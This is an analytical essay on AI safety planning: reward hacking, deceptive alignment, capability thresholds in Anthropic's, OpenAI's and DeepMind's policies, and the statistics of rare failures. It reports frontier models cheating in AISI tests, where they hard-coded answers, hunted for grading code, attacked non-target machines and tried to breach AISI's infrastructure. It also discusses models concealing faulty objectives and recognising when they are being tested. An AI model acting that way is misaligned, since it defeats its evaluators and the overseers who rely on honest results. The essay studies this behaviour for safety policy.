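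Later writers have reached very different conclusions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that general AI could learn to act deceptively if developers trained it like today's most capable models. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1 percent unless something makes it more likely. The thought experiment shows what to look for, but it cannot show which view is right because the writers disagree about what training actually produces.

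Steinhardt's example of how to handle such a danger is Fermi's uranium pile in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57, if left alone, it would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Fermi had been badly wrong about when a chain reaction would happen, but by the time he built the pile he had a theory of where the threshold lay, instruments to measure how close the pile was to it, and cadmium rods to slow the reaction. He ran the pile at half a watt for several minutes and shut it down. AI developers have no comparable theory or instruments, and Steinhardt thinks some failures could appear too quickly for them to wait and learn from the first one.

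### Safeguards for more capable systems

If abilities can change this much, a safeguard that works today may work only because the model is weak. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues required solutions from MIRI's research to apply to systems much more capable than existing ones. They rejected as a long-term solution anything that depends on a system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy.

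The bank might hide fake applications among the real ones to check that its scoring system treats everyone fairly. This works as long as the system cannot tell which are fake. A more capable system might recognise them, and the bank would keep getting perfect results from a check that no longer measured fairness. Taylor and colleagues use a similar case from video games. A program that learns by maximising its score may find a glitch that gives it points without playing properly. A better learner is more likely to find the glitch, so greater ability can make the program worse at what its designers wanted.

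Taylor and colleagues also considered systems that can represent what their programmers believe. If programmers discover that a system's objective is faulty, they will want to repair it. The system would better achieve the faulty objective if they never found out, so it has an incentive to conceal the fault. To guard against such cases, Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as a promise that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

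No one can give that guarantee for a large language model. Using the standard to decide which safeguards to use today would mean discarding some that could protect people for several years while researchers looked for better ones. The standard is more useful as a way to ask which limitation of the model each safeguard relies on, and how anyone will know when that limitation is gone.

### Horses, cars and the current way of building AI

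Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, raised a different objection in 2018, after an AI safety workshop organised by Open Philanthropy. His objection concerned medium-term research, such as how to specify rewards for systems more powerful than today's. Researchers often justify this work by saying that the results will also help with superintelligent AI. Gauthier thought they were overlooking the chance that engineers would build such an AI in a completely different way.

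He gives the example of horses in 1890s New York, which had more than 100,000 of them. They pulled everything from private cabs to double-decker buses. Their manure turned to dust in dry weather and ran through the streets in wet weather, and flies that bred in it spread typhoid. The average city horse worked for less than three years, and owners often left the carcasses in the road. Crossing sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, factories turned dead horses into glue, and carters took manure to designated blocks.

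A planner looking ahead would have seen two choices. The city could restrict horses, which would stall its growth, or find a way to remove more and more waste. Gauthier says he would have voted for removing the waste. Then electric trolleys and cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared. Cars brought exhaust fumes and made drunk driving much deadlier, which the planner could not have foreseen.

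Gauthier argues that AI researchers may be working on a problem that will vanish, as the manure did, or may have the right problem but a solution that works only for present technology. Runaway horses and cars both hit pedestrians, but the measures that protected people from horses are nothing like airbags and stop lights. Starting earlier doesn't help in either case, so this objection is more fundamental than the usual one that superintelligence is too far away. He asks researchers to choose questions and solutions that would survive if a basic assumption of the field turned out to be temporary. He also admits that he can't estimate how likely such a change is and is relying on intuition.

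The example leaves out that a city that removed its manure in 1895 saved people from typhoid that year, even though cars later made the work unnecessary. Some solutions also lasted. Car drivers still keep to one side of the road, as carriage drivers did, because rules for sharing a road depended less on the horse than manure carts did.

Several readers of Gauthier's draft replied that AI safety work might transfer in the same way. He agreed about the most philosophical work but was not convinced about the more technical work. Others suggested that safety research might itself produce the new way of building AI. Gauthier accepted that this was possible, but thought that much of this research was simply better machine learning and that calling it "safety" added nothing.

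Steinhardt's series contains the best evidence for the reply. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and in 2022 Steinhardt knew of no neural network that was immune, despite large changes in training methods. The main partial remedy, training on such examples, was also the same across networks. He compares this with the work of biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Colleagues advised against it because they thought the viruses too simple, but the discoveries led to genetic engineering. A reader objected that those biologists already knew a great deal about humans and could tell which findings might carry over, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligence.

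### Which assumptions have lasted

Gauthier listed features of machine learning that he thought might change, and expected most to be obsolete "within decades". Eight years later, it is too early to refute him, but his predictions have had mixed results so far.

The basic method is still in use. Developers adjust a network's parameters in small steps, using gradients to reduce its errors. They also still use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and still train a model before they deploy it. The boundary between training and deployment has become less sharp, because a deployed model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples without any change to its parameters. Steinhardt had expected this sort of learning to become more important, and warned that it could change behaviour faster than training does.

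The assumptions about what a system does have held up less well. Gauthier doubted that designers would keep specifying the effects of an agent's actions in advance, as a game programmer does in making a button cause a character to jump. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs can have effects that no designer specified. The idea of a separate system for each task has also faded, since one general-purpose model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions.

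This allows a partial test of Gauthier's argument. He wrote that the problem of specifying rewards would matter only if many of the old assumptions held, including the one about predetermined effects. That assumption no longer holds for the leading agents, but the problem remains.

### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called the problem "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that Etzioni praised. A system hacks its reward when it finds an easy way to satisfy its formal objective that defeats the designer's purpose. In their example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans could make more messes. If a designer noticed that a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewarded it for using bleach, the robot could pour the bleach down the drain.

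Most known examples of reward hacking at the time were harmless. Game-playing programs exploited glitches, and an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, because complexity creates more opportunities for it, much as longer programs have more bugs.

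By 2025 researchers had found similar behaviour in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some models looked for the code that would score their work, and others wrote expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute then measured this behaviour in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, each model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated rules. A second AI reviewed the record of every attempt for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task.

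Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The reviewing AI may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher. When asked afterwards, the models less than half the time described their cheating as wrong. A configuration error had made one exercise impossible to solve, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. It failed, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

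These results show the kind of behaviour the 2016 warning described, but they don't confirm that reward hacking becomes more common as models become more capable. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that it would increase with complexity, and Steinhardt that it would increase in larger models. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a good deal. However, its comparison covers only recent frontier models, and "cheating" is a broader term than reward hacking. The models were also not receiving rewards during the test, so the connection with rewards in training is an inference. Even if reward hacking is no more common, the possible harm has grown. A robot that closes its eyes leaves an office dirty, but a model that breaks into other computers can damage systems unrelated to its task.

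Some of the remedies also carried over. The 2016 paper recommended using ordinary computer security to isolate an agent from its reward signal, and secure design stopped the model that attacked AISI's infrastructure. The paper also suggested that separate systems could check each other, as the reviewing AI did. Both ideas depend little on how an agent works inside.

Human oversight of AI agents, including through their visible reasoning, is a safeguard that depends more on the present design, and it is doing worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Gauthier's warning applies here because developers could lose this safeguard even if they use it correctly.

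The evidence favours looking ahead for problems more clearly than it favours building finished solutions in advance. Reward hacking has remained unsolved in the ten years since 2016, which suggests that it takes a long time to solve and that researchers were right to start early. A sceptic can answer that a decade's head start produced no solution, and that most of the useful work had to wait for models that people could test.

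### What would settle the question

Reward hacking is an example chosen with hindsight. A fairer test would check whether each of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and each remedy it proposed, still applies to current models. Researchers could do the same for other agendas of the period, including MIRI's, so that failed predictions counted as much as successful ones.

Researchers could also set up the test before a new generation of models appears. The developers of each safeguard would state whether they expect it to keep working and which features of the models it relies on. Independent testers would then apply the safeguard, unchanged, to the new models. If safeguards usually kept working, Gauthier's objection would be much weaker. If they failed whenever the training method changed, researchers would do better to spend early funding on security, monitoring by separate systems and other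 measures that work from outside the model.

The lead-time argument needs a different kind of record, which would list when each type of failure first appeared in a laboratory, when it first caused serious harm, and when a reliable fix became available. Waiting for evidence from real systems would be reasonable if fixes usually came before the harm. If they usually came after it, people would have to start work sooner, and the size of the gap would show how much sooner.

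Steinhardt has proposed an experiment that could begin with existing models. Researchers would measure how easily a model fools human supervisors who have five seconds, two minutes or thirty minutes to judge its work. Repeating this with models of different sizes would show how much extra supervision each increase in ability requires. Researchers could then publish a prediction for the next model before testing it. An accurate prediction would show that studying current systems can help people prepare for their successors, at least from one model to the next. A large error would mean that supervisors had less time to prepare than the trend suggested.

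## The case for fixing in advance when to act

Capability thresholds let people prepare for dangerous AI without predicting when it will arrive. Developers state which abilities would call for which safeguards, then test each new model for those abilities.

The bank that hides fake applications among real ones could test twice a year whether its scoring system has begun to recognise them. It would give the system equal numbers of both to sort, so guessing would be right half the time. The directors might agree now on a threshold of 60 percent. If the system ever reaches it, the bank will bring in outside auditors before installing the next version. A director who expects the system to reach 60 percent next year can vote for this rule, and so can one who thinks it never will.

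The best argument for the rule is that it saves money. Suppose the auditors charge a million dollars a year and the system takes eight years to reach 60 percent. A bank that hired them today would spend eight million dollars before it needed them, while a bank with the rule would pay only for the tests during that time. The rule also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that early restrictions burden companies that have done nothing wrong, because the burden begins only after a test of a real system has found something.

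A threshold is meant to create the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never sound by itself. But the rule works only if the test detects the ability early enough for the safeguard to be ready before the ability becomes dangerous, so the warning time $W$ must be longer than the lead time $L$. If finding auditors takes a year and the system goes from 60 to 95 percent in six months, the rule fails even if everyone obeys it.

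### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a description of what a model could do with the precautions it required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful.

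A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. The company would deploy the model only if experts spent many hours trying to get its help with catastrophic misuse and failed.

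Anthropic left its higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) mostly undefined and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". Biosafety officials don't have to define levels for germs that don't exist yet, because the germs in their highest category already do.

The policy was much more exact about detection. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. If better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given ability, a model trained with the same amount of computing has twice the effective compute. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase, even during training, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. As a safety margin, it aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of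 the effective compute at which it expected real danger.

If the trigger level is 1 unit of effective compute and the danger level is 6, then in the worst case a model passes the company's test just below 1 and is next tested just below 4. Training can then continue to 6, about 50% more effective compute, while the testers finish their work.

Anthropic committed to pause training if a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The pause was essential to the scheme because the company could then take as long as it needed to prepare the safeguards without its own model improving in the meantime.

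After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. In one area of risk, the testers had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because their methods could not predict margins with any confidence. The company thought all these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin was still more serious than the delay, because the margin protected the company from overshooting.

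Anthropic changed both rules in October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the deadlines had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also dropped the sixfold figure because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

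### How far a model can move between tests

A rushed test may well miss more than a late one, so Anthropic had a good reason to wait longer. But a longer interval needs a larger margin. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and the tests are $T$ months apart, then between one test and the next it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

METR has estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months and, more recently, about every 4.3 months. Over six months, that length grows by a factor of 1.8 at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster one.

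Suppose a company expects danger when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. It sets its trigger at 20 hours and tests every six months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, a model just below the trigger at one test can manage about 36 hours at the next, so the company finds out in time. If the length doubles every 4.3 months, the model can manage about 53 hours by the next test, having passed the danger level about seven weeks earlier.

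The company also needs time to prepare the safeguard. If it keeps improving its models during this lead time, $L$, the margin has to cover that time as well, and the factor becomes $2^{(T+L)/d}$.

| What the margin has to cover | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months between tests | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months between tests | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 months between tests and 6 months to prepare a safeguard | 3.3 | 6.9 |

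With six months of preparation and the faster doubling time, the company in the example would have to set its trigger below six hours. If it promised to pause at the trigger instead, the trigger could be about 15 hours, because the formula would no longer include the lead time.

Thresholds therefore shorten the forecast but do not remove the need for one. The company needs to know only how fast an ability will grow over the next interval and the lead time, which is usually easier than predicting when it will reach 40 hours. The calculation assumes steady growth, though, and the networks that suddenly mastered new mathematics problems after long training did not improve steadily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

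A margin also has to cover what testers miss. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and measurement is getting harder in the area that worries Anthropic most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported this as a headline finding in METR's November update on the abilities that matter for automating AI research.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

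In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported some successes. Its staff had developed better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons because they needed to meet the ASL-3 standard, and the company had put all the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

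The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

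Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable national intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

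The main reason the company gives in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In the margin calculation, a pause stops the growth of only one company's models.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Crossing a threshold would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit crossing one. They also point out that the promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote in the later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

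The collective action problem is real, but ambiguity is a better argument for a wide margin than for removing the obligation. A company can agree to act as soon as it can no longer show that an ability is absent, and Anthropic took that precautionary approach when its own tests were unclear. Anthropic says the ambiguity mainly made its case less convincing to outsiders.

### What replaced it

The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It has thresholds for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for new kinds, for possibly misaligned systems that people rely on heavily, and for automated research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, or the safeguards it will then need. It describes the sort of argument for safety that a developer ought to be able to make,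 instead of listing required controls.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue that even a well-funded group could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require much stronger security. Anthropic does not commit to following its industry recommendations on its own.

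Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has deployed, including some that only its staff can use. The report describes the models' capabilities, risks and safeguards, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

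So a policy that began as a set of conditional promises now relies more on regular study of existing systems and on plans for future ones. Critics object that this leaves little to stop a dangerous release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy requires nothing before Anthropic deploys a model, and that Anthropic will decide whether its own argument is strong enough. A company can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it. Mowshowitz also points out that a report every three to six months is slow when new models appear every two months.

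Williams and Freund at first viewed the change mostly negatively, and worried that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after studying it closely, mainly because they think the roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent and help make up for the lost promise. They also think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to maintain a promise it would not keep. They remain concerned that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

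Outside reviewers have since tested some of the company's arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. This check was useful, but it came about three months after the report. Reviewers also work on terms that the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of the August report, although it removed nothing.

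### A threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters more than the others because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold will also be met if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

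Effective compute multiplies each year, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and training methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in a single year.

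Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this. If computing still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. New methods come from both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, she calculates that it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, she suggests that the current speed-up may be about tenfold. This estimate depends on a very simple model, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

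The company has had trouble wording the threshold. In February 2026 it described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Such a trend might continue unchanged, and the company wants to detect progress that is likely to accelerate further.

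Within months, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence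 the investigators had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

On 10 November, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

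METR's range runs from well below two to well above it, so Anthropic could not settle the question by measurement alone and relied on a forecast. A supporter of thresholds can reasonably reply that a safety margin is meant to make developers declare early that a threshold has been reached. The early declaration also fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since Anthropic made it under a policy that attaches less burdensome consequences to such a declaration.

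In its roadmap as of May 2026, Anthropic thought automated research was plausible as soon as early 2027 and expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. It declared the threshold met a little before that. One goal, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, was complete by October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But the target for keeping central records of all critical AI development, and having AI search them for signs of sabotage, was January 2027, and the target for a broad improvement in security was July 2027. Unless Anthropic finished these early too, they were not ready when it made the declaration.

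On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's current policy requires a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, but allows one in others. The decision shows that a company can pause without a fixed rule. The pause does less to limit automated research, because a model can contribute to research inside the company without a general release.

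Doubling the rate of progress also allows more growth between tests. Effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so it triples in six months. At the doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months, which would exceed the old sixfold margin. The 2023 policy required tests after each fourfold increase as well as at set intervals. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the normal rate and under four months at the doubled rate, so tests would have become more frequent automatically. Anthropic dropped this rule in the 2026 rewrite. The separate analyses of much more capable models may serve the same purpose, but the company decides when a model is different enough to need one.

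### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Code

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, stays closer to the original idea. It sets two capability thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could open up new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. It applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself.

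OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so it would be met much earlier. OpenAI's High level comes earlier still, when a model helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly says it is doing so.

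In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and pays more attention to the gap between tests. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In later versions, it kept the principle of a margin but, like Anthropic, dropped the specific numbers and referred instead to regular testing.

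The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in combining thresholds with forecasts. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached. They must also estimate when they will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain its assumptions.

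When these companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that work less well than expected. These are the main quantities missing from a simple threshold. However, the Code lets each company choose the size of its margin, so a company could satisfy the requirement with either a thoughtful calculation or a paragraph of general assurances. Regulators could check whether the margin was large enough if they asked for the assumed doubling time, the interval between tests and the lead time of each safeguard.

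### Dangers that nobody has listed

A threshold can protect people only from a danger that somebody has thought of. The bank's rule about fake applications would not reveal that its scoring system had begun refusing loans to people whose shopping suggested they were ill. The frameworks also leave out some familiar dangers. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list and dropped its references to cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI and Google still treat cyberattacks as a core test.

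The nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in late 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. Most also did not quantify the risk they would accept or state which abilities would make them stop development.

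These grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Some criteria are also easier to meet in industries such as aviation, which have long accident records to learn from. The weakness in finding unknown risks is harder to excuse, because a company can hire people to look for dangers its tests don't cover without having accident statistics.

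Better records would show how much this gap matters. After each serious AI incident, investigators could note whether the developer already had a threshold for the ability involved, whether a test had flagged it, and whether the safeguard was ready. If most incidents involved abilities that a test had flagged in time, companies could rely on thresholds and work on setting more accurate margins. If most involved abilities that no developer was tracking, companies would do better to spend more on monitoring real use and on open-ended research into what future models might do.

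## How risk grows with the number of uses

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so it stays the same whether a thousand or a billion people use the model. But the risk grows with the number of uses, so tests that were reassuring for a small product may show very little about a large one.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an algorithm fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and people use it $n$ times. The expected number of failures is $np$. If the uses are also independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one is therefore

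$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For an algorithm that is wrong once in a million uses, the two quantities grow as follows.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

At first, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure both grow in proportion to use. Once the expected number passes one, the chance levels off near certainty while the expected number keeps rising. A bank that wrongly refuses loans should care about the number of failures, because each refusal does about the same harm. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more. To keep that chance below 1 percent over $n$ uses, the chance of failure per use, $p$, has to be below about $0.01/n$. Every tenfold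 increase in use then requires another nine of reliability, and a billion uses require eleven nines.

It is easy to confuse the expected number of harmful answers with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful answer a day, but its formula treats this average as the chance of at least one. That chance is about 63 percent, since about 37 percent of days would have none.

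The average $np$ holds even if the uses are not independent. But if failures are correlated, most days have fewer failures and the worst days have many more.

### What a clean test record shows

Developers do not know $p$ and have to estimate it from tests. If they run $m$ tests and see no failures, $p$ is probably small, but the tests limit how small they can say it is. A clean record has probability $(1-p)^m$. The largest $p$ that would still produce one at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

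$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests without a failure is about 0.003, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This is not a best guess, and the true number may be zero, but a developer who has only those 1,000 tests cannot rule out 3,000 failures with 95 percent confidence.

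By the same rule, a developer needs $3n$ tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the expected number of failures in $n$ uses is at most one. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of even one failure is below 1 percent takes $300n$ such tests, more than any company can run before launching a product for a billion people.

### Driverless cars

Car makers face the same problem with deaths, which are rare per mile of driving. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

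That is the best case, because it assumes the cars kill no one. If they did sometimes kill people, measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to compare injury rates. Measuring the cars' safety also takes longer as they become safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

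Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes in which someone died or was seriously injured (about three instead of 58). This is strong evidence that no test before release could have matched, and most of it came from carrying passengers.

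Waymo still does not give a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. It has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but at the national rate they used, only about three people would die over that distance. If one died instead, the difference could easily be luck.

The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has still driven too few freeway miles, and it combines many versions of the software. The rule of three strictly applies only to a system that doesn't change. If a new version could be worse than the old one, its count of clean miles restarts at zero. Waymo therefore assesses each new version by other methods before release, and later checks those assessments against the crash record.

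### Situations that a small fleet rarely meets

Waymo reported in an update on its safety record that it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about four times a week. Google's early cars would have encountered it about once every six years.

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The checks dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company was refining them to match its "current scale". An estimate that treated the cars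 as independent would have missed this failure. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, likewise warned against treating each car separately.

Other faults depended on unusual road conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo recalled the software because, on faster roads, it could slow a car down and then let it drive into standing water. The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

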